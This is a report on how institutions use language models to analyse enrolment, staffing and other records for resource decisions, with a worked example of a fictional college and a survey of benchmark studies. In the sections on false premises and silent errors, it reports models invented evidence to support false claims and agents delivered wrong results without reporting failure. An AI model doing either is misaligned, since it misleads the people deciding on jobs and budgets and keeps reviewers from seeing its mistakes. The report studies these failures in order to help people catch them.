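# Using large language models to analyse institutional data for resource allocation: errors, checks and human review

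## What happens when an institution asks a language model about its data

A large language model (LLM, or simply model) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot run on such models, most of which can also write program code. Universities, schools, hospitals and public agencies have begun to use them to analyse their own records, including enrolments, staffing, spending, contracts and survey comments. An administrator types a question in ordinary English, such as "which programmes are shrinking?", and gets a written answer about a minute later, often with a table and a recommendation.

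The institution may use the answer to make a decision about money or people. For example, a college might close a degree programme or leave a teaching post empty, a hospital might move nurses between wards, a ministry might end a grant or a contract, and a school district might set the number of places at each school. Most of these decisions are slow and expensive to undo, and finding a mistake in the spreadsheet later does not restore a department that has lost its staff.

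In American colleges, the institutional research office does much of the work of preparing such figures. The Association for Institutional Research (AIR), the professional body for these offices, surveyed 552 of them in 2024. Reporting and decision support took up 61% of their work, and senior leaders were the most frequent users of what the offices produced. *Adapting in a Time of Change* (Keller, 2025) reports from the same survey that the offices had an average of 3.8 full-time staff, and that 41% of those at private non-profit four-year colleges had one person or fewer. Of the office heads, 51% rated their colleagues' understanding of institutional data in the bottom two levels of a four-level scale. A tool that writes analyses on demand is bound to appeal to such colleges, but they also have the fewest people able to check its output.

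### How widely institutions use models for analysis

AIR's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Institutional Research/Effectiveness* (2024) reports that in November 2023, 82% of respondents rated their office's use of generative AI as absent or reactive. Two years later, individual use was more common. *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, from the higher education technology association EDUCAUSE, draws on 1,960 responses from college staff and faculty in autumn 2025. Of these respondents, 94% had used AI tools for work in the previous six months, 30% to analyse quantitative data and 32% to analyse qualitative data. Only 54% knew of any policy on such use, and 56% had used tools that their institution did not provide. Invitations went out by email through professional associations, so people interested in AI were probably more likely to respond.

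Formal adoption is much rarer. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Academic Operations* (Kilgore, 2025) reports a September 2025 survey of 167 US institutions, in which 11% used AI in academic operations such as scheduling and programme analysis, and another 11% were introducing it. Of those 38 institutions, 21 applied it to data analysis and reporting, 15 to forecasting student demand and 9 to the analysis of academic programmes. Together with the EDUCAUSE figures, this suggests that employees do a good deal of model-based analysis on their own initiative, using tools and methods their institution hasn't chosen.

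The staff who assess teaching and student learning are heavier users. In *GenAI Survey for Higher Education Assessment Professionals*, Slotnick, Boeing and Grillo Pinnelli (2025) found that 54% of those who used generative AI applied it to data analysis. When Slotnick and colleagues repeated the survey in spring 2026, 79% of assessment leaders used generative AI regularly or occasionally, and 87% had taught themselves. They warn that their convenience sample leans towards professionally engaged staff.

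Official inventories are the best evidence of how governments use AI. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the 2025 US federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI in 56 agencies, 1,818 of them in pilot or in operation. That total covers every kind of AI, so LLM analysis accounts for only part of it. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot for summarising long reports, charting data sets and generating code, with at most 100 users for each. New Zealand's 2025 inventory, in Digital.govt.nz's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, has 272 uses from 70 agencies, and officials used AI tools to help analyse the agencies' responses.

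Statistical offices are also adopting AI. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 41 organisations in which 46% were using or trying AI for data processing and 39% for analysis. At the US Census Bureau, LLMs now help to sort survey answers about people's jobs into standard categories, which spares clerks about 500,000 cases a year. In *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI* (Gerard, 2026), the bureau's Lynda Laughlin says that an agency using LLMs this way has to know where the errors concentrate, how they affect the published statistics and when a person must still review the results.

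### Three ways of getting an answer

None of these counts shows how the models arrived at their figures, which matters a great deal for the reliability of an answer. An LLM produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes how likely each possible next piece is, based on the question, any material supplied with it and the answer so far, and then selects one. It does not look up a record or add a column of numbers in that step.

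If an administrator asks which programmes are shrinking but supplies no data, a language model that answers will draw on its training data, such as news stories about closing language departments, national statistics and other colleges' reports. The better response is to request the file, but some models may instead describe what a typical college would find. That description can be useful as background on national trends, but it is guesswork about this particular college.

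More often, the administrator pastes in a table or uploads a document. If the material is too long, many products first search it for passages that match the question and give the model only those, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can now quote real figures, but any total, percentage or ranking it adds is still generated text, with no calculation that anyone could inspect. The answer also leaves out any row that the search missed.

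An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes code or a database query, a computer runs it, and the model reads the output and decides what to do next. When a figure comes from code execution, a program has computed it from the data. The arithmetic is then as dependable as any other software's, but the model still chooses which records to keep, which years to compare and whom to count as a student, and it can choose badly. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that load and clean a data set, choose a statistical method, draw charts and revise the plan when an intermediate result looks wrong. It notes that small errors can cascade over a long piece of work. More than 90% of the 45 agents it reviews had no explicit trust and safety mechanisms, though that 2025 count may not reflect newer products.

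The three ways have different error rates, but one chat window may offer all of them and switch between them within a single answer. To find out whether a program computed a figure, a user has to look for the program.

### Why institutional data are difficult

Chance variation in small counts is the most common problem. A programme that attracts an average of 25 new students a year will enrol between 20 and 30 in most years, and occasionally 15 or 35, without any change in its appeal. As a rule of thumb, chance usually moves a count by about its square root, which is 5 students (20%) for a count of 25 and 50 students (2%) for a count of 2,500. Percentages of a small group could also mislead, so Kilgore reports the 38 AI-using institutions as counts.

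Definitions also change. Colleges split programmes, merge departments and alter the rule for counting part-time students, and each change causes a jump in the series unrelated to demand. The federal AI inventory is an example. Global Government Forum reports that it grew by 105% over the year, from 1,757 uses. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reports growth of nearly 70%, which implies a starting figure of about 2,100. Both use practically the same total for 2025, so they must have used different figures for the year before.

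Words in the question can be just as vague. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, built 1,420 test problems from published analyses of real data. One asks for the correlation between budget and rating in low-budget horror films. An analyst can reproduce the published figure, −0.1259, only by defining "low-budget" as under $1,000,000. Similarly, "shrinking" could mean a fall in new students or in all students, since last year or since 2022, by one person or by a tenth.

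The data also cover few years and many units. Five annual counts are only five data points, and one of them may come from an abnormal year. Older records may exist, but they often use older definitions. Institutions rarely look at one unit alone, and among 40 programmes or 200 schools, a few will look alarming in any year by chance.

### The example college

A fictional college shows how these difficulties can occur together. It enrols about 1,400 new students a year in 40 degree programmes, half of which take in fewer than 25 each. The college has a budget gap of $2 million, and an analyst uploads a file of five years of enrolment figures to a model and asks which programmes are shrinking. The model returns a two-page memo that lists seven programmes as "in decline", with a percentage beside each. According to the memo, closing them would save slightly more than the college needs.

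Accounting, History and Media Studies are among the seven. The file has these figures for them, and for Film, a programme code that the college created in 2025:

| New students each autumn | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 118 | 104 | 93 | 81 | 70 |
| History | 24 | 29 | 22 | 30 | 20 |
| Media Studies | 64 | 61 | 66 | 34 | 33 |
| Film | – | – | – | 29 | 32 |

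All three programmes have the same label in the memo, in the same confident prose. The rows look quite different from one another.

### P-values and confidence intervals

The number of new History students fell by a third in a year, from 30 to 20. Statisticians have two standard tools for judging whether a drop like this is a real decline or chance variation.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. If History was equally attractive in both years, each of the 50 students was as likely to arrive in one year as in the other, which is like tossing a coin 50 times. A split of 30 to 20, or a more lopsided one, turns up in about 20% of such trials, so the p-value is 0.20. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, and the History result is well above that threshold. Institutional researchers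 use p-values routinely. Keller gives one below 0.001 for the difference in office size between public four-year colleges, which average 5.5 staff, and other colleges, which average 2.9.

The calculation behind a p-value assumes that only chance was at work, so a p-value of 0.20 does not mean there is a 20% probability that the fall was due to chance, though people often read it that way. Nor does it show that History is stable, because data on so few students are weak evidence either way.

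A confidence interval, which is a range of values for the true change that are reasonably compatible with the data, shows that weakness. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. For History, the interval runs from a fall of about 62% to a rise of about 17%. If the counts had been 300 and 200, the percentage fall would have been the same, but the interval would have run from a fall of 44% to a fall of 20%, with a p-value far below 0.001. Readers of a memo that gives only "down 33%" can't tell these two cases apart.

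### Five ways the answer can be wrong

Practitioners already complain about bad output. One respondent to Slotnick and colleagues wrote of "content that is false and conclusions that are lacking", and others wrote about the time double-checking takes. These complaints cover several different failures, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

An invented figure is a number with no source in the data. The memo might state that applications to History dropped by 36%, although the college's file records only enrolments.

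A silent error occurs when an analysis runs without warning and returns a plausible but wrong result. For example, in 2025 the college moved its film students out of Media Studies and gave them their own programme code. The two programmes together enrolled 63 new students that year, against 66 the year before, but a script that adds up new students by programme shows Media Studies losing nearly half its intake.

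When chance variation is presented as a trend, every figure is correct but the interpretation is wrong. History's intake has moved up and down around 25 for five years, but the memo describes the latest low as a decline. The term "hallucinated trend" covers both this error and invented figures, because in both cases the model's output contains a rise, fall or relation that the data do not support.

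Overfitting is a forecasting error in which a curve follows chance variation in past data so closely that it predicts new data badly. For example, a fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five of History's counts but predicts minus 101 new students for autumn 2027. Real cases are harder to spot because the forecast is usually believable.

The last failure is an overstated summary, which goes beyond what the results support. It can occur even when the calculation is correct. The number of new accounting students did fall every year, from 118 to 70. But if the memo reads "students no longer want accounting degrees, and the programme will not recover", it adds a cause and a prediction that five enrolment counts from one college cannot establish.

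## Setting the question and connecting the model to the data

The analyst at the example college asked a model which programmes were shrinking, assuming that some were and leaving "shrinking" undefined. The analyst uploaded a file of figures, but many people ask such a question without supplying any data. Users choose both the question and the data source before any calculation, and a bad choice of either can spoil the answer even if every later step is right.

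### One hundred questions without data

Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, a policy research organisation in Washington, tested how models respond when the user supplies only a question. In early 2026 they put 100 questions about education and work to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions covered ten topics and were written from the standpoint of parents, advocates, researchers, data analysts, congressional staff and career advisers. They asked each question in a new conversation, with no special instructions and only the model's default tools.

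On general questions, 17% of the answers had critical accuracy problems. The models were mostly good at defining a term or describing where to find data. The share rose to 58% on questions about specific institutions, such as the enrolment of a particular school, and to 79% when the user asked for code.

Two of the errors concerned enrolment. In one case, a college was growing, but a model reported it as declining because the national trend was down. That answer matches what most people have heard about American colleges, so few readers would think to check it. In the other case, the question contained a false premise about a school in Dallas, and the model accepted the premise and explained it.

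Tyagi and colleagues also found that models sometimes answered a different question from the one in the prompt, and that wrong information was hard to detect. Pointing the models to the right sources and tools, the first remedy most users would try, did not improve the results.

### Questions that assume their answer

The Dallas case is an example of a common weakness. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) measured how much the wording of a question affects a model's answer. They tested models on about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge, wording each claim in five ways, from neutral to insistent. The right-hand column below applies their five levels to the example college.

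| Wording | What the user conveys | A version for the History programme |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No assumption | Did History's intake change between 2022 and 2026? |
| Mild | A tentative belief | I think History is shrinking. Is that right? |
| Unequivocal | A settled belief, with evidence behind it | What do the figures tell us about why History is shrinking? |
| Writing request | A wish for a text that supports the claim | Write a report on the decline of History. |
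| Writing demand | A demand for evidence and citations | Write a report proving the decline of History, with figures the board can cite. |

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average over the five levels, and 37% to 70% at the most insistent level. Switching reasoning on raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points and made the answers more decisive, including the wrong ones. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers that supported false claims and found invented evidence in about 12%, almost all of it in response to the two kinds of writing prompt.

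This matters for institutions because "write me a memo on the decline in X" is an ordinary office request. The test differs from office use in that the models had no data file that could contradict the claim. A model that can run code on the college's file is more likely to notice that History shows no steady decline, but a request for a memo on the decline doesn't include an instruction to check.

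One possible remedy is to have the model look for false assumptions before it answers. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) examines giving a model the question, a list of the question's hidden assumptions and some retrieved evidence, and having it comment on them before answering. It finds that weak checking of this kind lowers accuracy on ordinary questions, so a general instruction to be sceptical may do harm. It is safer for the analyst to look up the premise in the data or ask about it in a separate, neutral question.

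Names in the data can also affect a model's conclusions. In one example from *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a collection of tests of causal reasoning, a model received identical data about a drink under two brand names. It inferred a healthy effect for "HealthPlus" and an unhealthy one for "UltraSugar". Other experiments have found that wording can affect purely statistical results too. Programmes such as "History" and "Nursing" have reputations, so an analyst might replace their names with numbers before the calculation. The analyst should sort out splits and mergers first, because the names "Film" and "Media Studies" are the best clue that the two programmes belong together.

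### Giving the model the data

A pilot at the US General Services Administration, which provides shared services to federal agencies, helps to explain why pointing a model to a data source is not enough. *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data* (Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests run in July and August 2025. The tests used two public data sets: CDC PLACES, which gives health estimates for counties and smaller areas, and USAspending, which records federal contracts, grants and loans. Many of the questions had a single correct figure as the answer, such as the percentage of adults in Miami-Dade County who had asthma in 2022.

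In the first round, ChatGPT (running GPT-4.1) and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the figures themselves. They got 2.1% of the PLACES figures right and none of the USAspending ones. On PLACES, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer in 73% of trials, while Gemini declined to answer in 63%. Many wrong answers came from confusing the year of collection with the year of release. PLACES publishes its data two years after collection, so the figures for 2022 are in the 2024 release, but the models usually tried the 2022 release. The same mistake can happen with college data wherever "2025" could mean the autumn when students arrived, the academic year or the year of the report.

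The same models were good at explaining the data. ChatGPT answered 93% of questions about PLACES's methods correctly, and Gemini 88%. A user who tests a tool by asking it to describe a data set could easily trust the tool's numbers too much.

In the second round, the team tried to improve ChatGPT's answers by changing the prompts. Naming the data set, asking for citations and asking the model to explain its choice of source made almost no difference. When they asked for a database query instead of an answer, only 17% of the queries were valid. But when they pasted the correct database record into the prompt, the model gave the right figure nearly every time. The model couldn't retrieve the data itself, which is probably also why directions to sources did not help in the Urban Institute's test.

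The team then built a direct connection using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside data and software. The connection works in steps:

1. The model receives a list of tools, each with a description and the settings it needs.
2. For a question about dental visits in Worcester County in 2018, the model picks the tool for PLACES data and fills in the year, the code for dental visits and the type of area.
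3. Ordinary software turns these settings into a database query and runs it.
4. The model receives the result and writes the answer.

The model no longer has to search web pages or write a query from scratch, and a reviewer can check the few settings it chose.

With the connection, Claude Sonnet 4 answered all the PLACES questions correctly and 89.5% of the 19 USAspending questions that the tools covered. The two scores average 95%, up from almost zero in the first round. This comparison somewhat overstates the connection's benefit, because the rounds used different models and partly different questions, and seven of the 19 questions concerned definitions, which models had answered well without help. The pilot's summary gives the improvement as 18% to 95%, which is still very large.

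The connection had a worrying side effect on three further USAspending questions, which needed data it did not provide. The model had tended to give no answer to such questions before it had the connection, but afterwards it sometimes applied an unsuitable tool and returned a wrong figure. An institution can test for this by asking something that its data can't answer. The example college's file has no data on applications, so the analyst could ask how applications to History have changed and see whether the model supplies a number.

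FedScoop reports that the Census Bureau and several other agencies are exploring MCP. A college with 40 programmes doesn't need a direct connection for a table of 200 figures, because uploading the right extract has the same effect as pasting in the record did in the pilot. A direct connection is worth the work when staff ask many different questions about a large database that changes every day, such as a hospital's staffing records.

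Either way, the records leave the office. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic coding without the cloud* that data typically go to models that other companies run in the cloud. They describe a test for open-weight models, which an institution can download and run on its own computers. The test compares a model's code and cleaned data with scripts that prepare six rounds of a British cohort study. Counts by programme reveal little about any student, but an analyst should upload records of individual students only to a system that the institution has approved for them.

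### Running code on the data

Most of the pilot's questions were about figures that already existed. Institutions often need figures that have to be calculated, and for these it matters a great deal whether the model can run a program. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) describes an evaluation by Mathematica, a policy research company, with 35 tasks on the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau. The models worked on microdata, in which each row is one anonymous person or household. Each row has a weight, the number of people or households it stands for, and an analysis that ignores the weights gives wrong totals for the population. Some tasks involved describing the population, while others involved causal inference, which means estimating whether one thing changed another.

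Each model did the tasks under two conditions. In the reasoning-only condition, it had no data and could not run code, and its errors were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion. A right answer could only be a good guess or a figure remembered from training, so the researchers used this condition mainly to check whether the answers had leaked into the training data. In the other condition, the model wrote Python code, ran it on the real data and revised it.

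Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), in an article with the same title, report that accuracy on the descriptive tasks then ranged from 75% to 92% across models. Accuracy varied more on the causal tasks. ChatGPT 5.1 got all of the causal tasks right but not all of the population estimates, so a model that does well on tasks that look more advanced may still make mistakes on simpler ones.

Because the two conditions differ in both data access and code, the evaluation can't show how much of the gain came from each. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* also found substantial gains when models could use code, so code probably helps on its own. Either way, an institution should supply the data and require a program for every figure, so that a colleague can read the code, which can be wrong even when it runs.

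### Explaining what the data mean

Nigenda and colleagues found that poorly labelled variables, ambiguous descriptions and weak documentation lowered accuracy across models. *LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in more detail, using 505 questions from official publications based on 17 US national surveys. The models received the raw data and documentation averaging 263,000 tokens (roughly 200,000 words), but not the publications with the answers. They had to find the right variables, weights and population before calculating anything.

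GPT-5, the best model, matched the published figures to within 5% on 69% of the questions. It gave an answer in the right format to 91%, so for more than a fifth of the questions its answer looked complete but was wrong. A setting that made the model reason for longer didn't help, and removing its keyword search reduced the score to 58%. Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was finding information in the documents. One survey was an exception, with comparatively good results despite very long documentation. The researchers think this is because its data file already contained many ready-made variables.

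Larger documents therefore do not solve the problem. *Measuring Large Language Model Understanding of Federal Statistical Data*, from America's DataHub, reports that models often miss footnotes, release notes and revision notes unless the prompt mentions them. America's DataHub also reports that another project under the same programme found that people still had to join up definitions scattered across file headers, web pages and PDFs. FCSM, the US government's committee on statistical methods, recommended in 2025 that agencies give AI systems detailed context about each data element.

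The usual form for this is a data dictionary, a short document with one entry for each column of the file. An example in *Democratizing Access to Education Data*, a presentation about the Urban Institute's education data portal, explains a column on how urban a school's location is: 1 stands for a large city, 2 for a midsize city, 3 for the urban fringe of a large city, and so on. Without that entry, a program would happily compute an average location of 2.4, which means nothing. The example college's dictionary could be as short as this:

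| Column | Meaning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Year | The autumn in which students arrived | Not the academic year or the date of the report |
| Programme code | The degree programme at entry | In 2025, Film separated from Media Studies |
| New students | Everyone starting the programme, full-time or part-time, counted on 15 October | Excludes students who transfer from another programme at the college |
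| A dash | The programme code did not exist that year | Not a zero |

A script that misreads Film's dashes in the last row as zeros would report that the programme grew from nothing to 32 students, and might produce a recommendation to expand it.

All the models in these tests now have successors, which probably make fewer errors, so the percentages are better evidence of where errors concentrate than of how often they occur today. An office can test its own tool on 10 or 20 questions whose answers it already knows, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. America's DataHub advises including ambiguous and unusual cases, because a good average score can hide errors on them.

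### Defining the question

Even a perfect data file can contain more than one correct answer to a question. For example, PLACES gives two figures for the share of adults in West Lafayette, Indiana, who lacked social support in 2022: 26.5% unadjusted and 22.3% adjusted for age. Anyone comparing the town with a place that has an older population should use the age-adjusted figure. If the question doesn't specify which figure to use, the model has to select one, and its answer may not indicate that it did.

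A testable question fixes four things in writing:

- **The measure** is what to count. New students, all students and credit hours can move in different directions.
- **The population** is whom to count. Part-time students, transfers and students with two majors are the usual sources of disagreement.
- **The period** is which years to use, and whether any year was abnormal.
- **The comparison** is what to set the figure against, such as earlier years, the whole college or similar colleges. A programme that lost 10% of its intake while the college lost 15% has gained ground.

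The wording should also allow for every possible result. "Which programmes are shrinking?" invites a list of declining programmes, so it is better to ask "How has each programme's intake changed?", which lets the model report growth or no change as well. It is also worth telling the model to say if the data can't answer part of the question.

Some questions cannot be answered reliably from the data, and it is better to find this out early. In the federal pilot, one question was which of two Texas counties had the higher rate of diabetes. The reference answer was that one county's estimate was slightly higher, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the counties.

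### Fixing the plan before seeing the results

An analyst who has seen the results can always find a sensible reason to adjust the question. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026) illustrates this with a composite case in which a health insurer wants to know whether a new approval rule has reduced unnecessary scans. A simple before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 3%, which is not statistically significant. The analyst asks the AI assistant to adjust for age and sex, and the fall becomes 5% (p = 0.08). Leaving out emergency scans, which the rule doesn't cover, increases the fall to 7% (p = 0.03). Keeping only people who were insured for the whole period increases it to 9% (p = 0.01), and the team reports this result.

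Each change is defensible, but the team has tried four analyses and reported the most favourable one. A p-value of 0.01 no longer means what it normally would, because its calculation assumes a single analysis. People did this long before AI, but with a model each new version takes seconds instead of hours, and the chat makes it feel like a refinement. Unless the analyst keeps a log, the team may have no usable record of the versions it dropped.

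Ashton's proposed remedy, the analysis contract, adapts the advance plans that clinical trials use. It has three conditions, all of which the analyst must complete before the model runs anything:

1. **What the method needs.** The analyst lists the method's requirements and decides what happens if the data fail to meet them. A "stop" means that the analysis can't go ahead as planned. A "flag" means that it needs an extra documented check, and a "branch" leads to further requirements for that particular design.
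2. **What the data provide.** The analyst checks the file against this list, including who produced it, how they changed it and whether definitions stayed the same. Ashton considers a plot of the raw data the most important single check.
3. **What would count against the result.** The analyst names one main analysis, states which findings would make it untrustworthy and promises to disclose every version tried. The analyst also declares whether the team has a stake in the answer.

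In another of Ashton's composite cases, thirty school districts adopt a reading programme in 2023, and a model finds a statistically significant improvement in test scores. But the state also introduced a new reading test with a different scale that year, so the apparent improvement reflects the change of test. Comparing scores from before and after 2023 requires the same test throughout. Writing down that requirement and checking it would have stopped the analysis before it produced a significant result.

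The contract takes time to prepare when people are waiting for an answer. Someone has to know the method's requirements, trace the history of the data, and adapt the checklist to each method and, in part, to each kind of data. A second person also has to review the contract. Ashton warns that asking a model whether the data meet the requirements may simply produce a yes, and argues for a reviewer who doesn't report to the sponsor of the analysis. Finding such a reviewer is hard for the many small colleges where, as Keller's survey found, institutional research is the job of one person or fewer. For a decision as large as closing a programme, a colleague from the finance office or another college could be the reviewer.

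A plan also reduces flexibility, since the data may reveal something important that nobody planned for. The usual solution is to report such findings separately, as ideas to test on new data. A plan can also fail because people depart from it, which Ashton expects when their organisation rewards favourable results.

Nobody has yet tested the contract systematically in practice. Ashton designed it for causal claims, not for descriptions or forecasts. A college that only wants to know how its intake has changed doesn't need the full version, but the data check and the advance commitment are still useful, and for a simple question they fit on one page.

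### The example college's question, rewritten

With the data dictionary attached, a testable version of the college's question could read:

> For each degree programme, use code to calculate the average number of new students in autumn 2022 and 2023, the average in autumn 2025 and 2026, and the percentage change between them. Count Film as part of Media Studies. Do the same for the whole college. List every programme, and mark rises and falls of 20% or more. If you cannot answer part of this from the file, say so. Do not suggest causes or recommend closures.

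The results for the three programmes in the memo can easily be worked out by hand. Accounting falls by 32%, from an average of 111 new students to 75.5. History falls by 6%, from 26.5 to 25. Media Studies, including Film, rises by 2%, from 62.5 to 64. Only Accounting's fall exceeds the 20% threshold, although the memo described all three programmes as in decline.

The choice of years can change which programmes the 20% rule picks out. Comparing only 2025 with 2026 would have shown falls of 33% in History and 14% in Accounting, so the rule would have picked out History but not Accounting. Two-year averages are reasonable because they smooth out some of the chance variation in small programmes, but the analyst has to choose them before seeing which programmes they favour. The one-page plan should therefore be dated and record the years, the 20% mark and the treatment of Film. It could add that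 the office will distrust the results if the programme figures don't add up to the college's official total.

The rewritten question leaves out the $2 million because the file contains no costs, so the savings in the memo can't have come from it. To estimate savings, the college needs a separate question and data on what each programme spends, what its students pay, which of its courses other programmes rely on, and how long the college must keep teaching the students already enrolled.

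## Checking the calculation for silent errors

Even with a precise question and a good data dictionary, a model may write a program that calculates something other than what was asked. The program will stop if the computer can't carry out an instruction, but it won't stop because the instructions calculate the wrong thing.

Suppose the example college wants to know how many students each department teaches, so it can share out teaching posts. It has 5,000 students. Biology has 300 of them, the same number as a year ago. In autumn 2026 the registrar changed Biology's programme code from BIO to BIOL, but only for new students, so 60 students have the new code and 240 still have the old one. The list that assigns each programme to a department contains only BIO.

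To count students by department, the model's script has to combine the student file with the programme list, an operation called a join. The most common kind, an inner join, keeps a student only if the student's code appears in both tables. It drops the 60 students with the code BIOL, which isn't in the programme list, and gives no warning because an inner join is supposed to drop unmatched rows. The script then counts 240 Biology students, compares that with last year's 300 and reports a fall of 20%. Although every remaining record is correct, a memo based on the result might recommend leaving a Biology post empty.

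### What goes wrong inside the program

Joins can also add rows. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It paired every entry in one with every entry in the other, which produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

Sometimes the program starts with the wrong records. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find well-reviewed children's books but fetched at most 200 reviews and 500 books, a limit nobody had asked for. Similarly, a college's data extract might leave out part-time students or still include students who have withdrawn.

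A wrong definition is harder to spot, because the records are right and the formula looks reasonable. Another agent in the same study had to find the decade whose books had the highest average rating. It averaged the ratings for each book and then averaged those averages, so a book with one review counted as much as a book with a thousand. The same mistake can distort a college's retention rate. If 56 of 70 Accounting students return for a second year (80%) and 10 of 20 History students do (50%), the average of the two rates is 65%, but the overall rate is 73%, because 66 of the 90 students returned.

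Some errors are simple mistakes in extracting or computing numbers. Ma and colleagues found a program that took 1932 from a book's ISBN as the publication year, when the book was published in 2004. Another program searched patient records for "MALE" and also matched "FEMALE". Units can also be wrong, as when a table of refunds shows cents instead of dollars.

Finally, a program can contain a number that no file supplied. To estimate savings without any cost data, for example, a script might simply set the cost of each student at $12,000 and do correct arithmetic from there. (An invalid statistical test also runs without complaint, but that problem belongs with telling a trend from chance.)

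### How common silent errors are

Yan and colleagues measured how often a failed analysis looks like a successful one. They ran DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly reviews its own plans and results, on 1,054 tasks from three public tests of data analysis. It scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of these (70%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure, and in only 84 did it deliver nothing. The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, so stronger models would probably make fewer errors. Still, on these tasks the lack of an error message was weak evidence that the answer was right.

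Ma and colleagues' Data Agent Benchmark more closely resembles messy, real institutional data. They interviewed six companies building data agents, then wrote 104 questions on 17 data sets. They deliberately damaged the data in the ways the companies had described. For example, the same book might appear as "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another, which is another form of the BIO and BIOL problem. Such mismatches affect 73% of the questions.

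Three agents each tried every question five times. The agent running GPT-5.5 was right in 57% of attempts, compared with 52% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores slightly overstate accuracy because the scoring accepts any response that contains the correct answer, even if it also contains wrong information.

About 90% of the wrong answers came from a plan that could never have worked or from faulty implementation of a sound plan, and 11% came from using the wrong table or column. GPT-5 assigned these labels to 196 failed runs, and a researcher who rechecked 30 of them agreed completely on 20, so the exact shares are uncertain. When GPT-5.4 repeated the labelling, planning and implementation errors were still the two main causes.

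Yan and colleagues, by contrast, found that wrong scope or selection was the largest group of silent errors. The two studies may disagree less than it seems, because Ma and colleagues count a forgotten condition as a bad plan, even though it causes the program to include the wrong records. In both cases, finding the right file is usually the easy part, so reviewers should focus most of their checking on what the program does with it.

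Warning the agents about damaged data did not help much. When Ma and colleagues removed the hints describing the damage, no agent's average accuracy changed by more than four percentage points, though the effect varied by question. On federal contract data, agents without hints could miss the damaged identifiers entirely and return a wrong answer. On one question about customer records, an agent with hints abandoned a correct answer because it applied a warning meant for other questions. A data dictionary should therefore specify the exact column and years each warning covers.

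Tests with other kinds of data had similar results. In *DataSpace*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 410 tasks that required finding the relevant material among databases, documents and videos and returning a complete table. An answer with a single missing row counted as wrong. The best accuracy was 66%, and all six models were less accurate on tasks with joins. Accuracy with the same model also varied by 15 percentage points depending on the software around it, which supplies the tools and instructions. An institution therefore can't judge a product's accuracy just from which model it uses. In *DSAgentBench* (2026), which tests whole data-science projects on a real computer, the best of 15 models completed 57% of tasks, although some failures came from trouble operating the computer.

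In September 2026, the database company ClickHouse published *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026), which tested 28 models on 201 questions based on ones its employees had asked an internal assistant. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 76.6%. Code almost never failed to run. In every model with a substantial number of failures, a wrong plan accounted for 53% to 82% of them. However, the company had no verified answers. Instead, three models answered each question, and the company treated any result that at least two agreed on as correct. Two models can make the same mistake, so the scores partly measure agreement among models.

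### A right answer from a wrong calculation

A program can return the correct figure even when its calculation is wrong. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 100 questions about databases. Of the queries it wrote, 84 ran and 20 returned the expected answer. In 11 of those 20, the calculation failed the researchers' checks, for example because it used the wrong filter or grouping.

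A script can contain an error and still give the correct result if the error makes no difference to the current data. For example, a script that doesn't exclude withdrawn students will give the correct total in October if nobody has withdrawn yet, but will count too many students in March, after some have. Checking the October total wouldn't reveal the error, so an office could approve the script and reuse it in spring.

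The experiment's percentages may be inaccurate. Ma and colleagues cite an audit that found annotation errors in 52.8% of this question set, so some answers marked wrong and some calculations marked invalid may have been correct. Whatever the exact rate, a reviewer has to check the calculation as well as the result, particularly if the office plans to run the calculation again.

### Why an institution needs the same answer every time

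AA-AnalystAgent, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, counts a question as solved only if a model answers it correctly in all five attempts. This is stricter than the average accuracy that most tests report. The test has 80 questions on spreadsheets and documents from 14 fields, including health spending and government budgets. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), the best of 26 models in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, solved 54% of the questions.

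The stricter measure suits an institution because the office usually runs an analysis only once, so it gets one of the five possible answers and can't tell which. Two deans who ask the same question could bring different figures to the same meeting, and next year's report could show a change caused only by rerunning the model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks at least once but only 41% every time. On the 40% it solved only some of the time, running the analysis again would have a fair chance of revealing a disagreement. Repeating the analysis is less useful on the 19% it never solved, because the model may return the same wrong figure each time.

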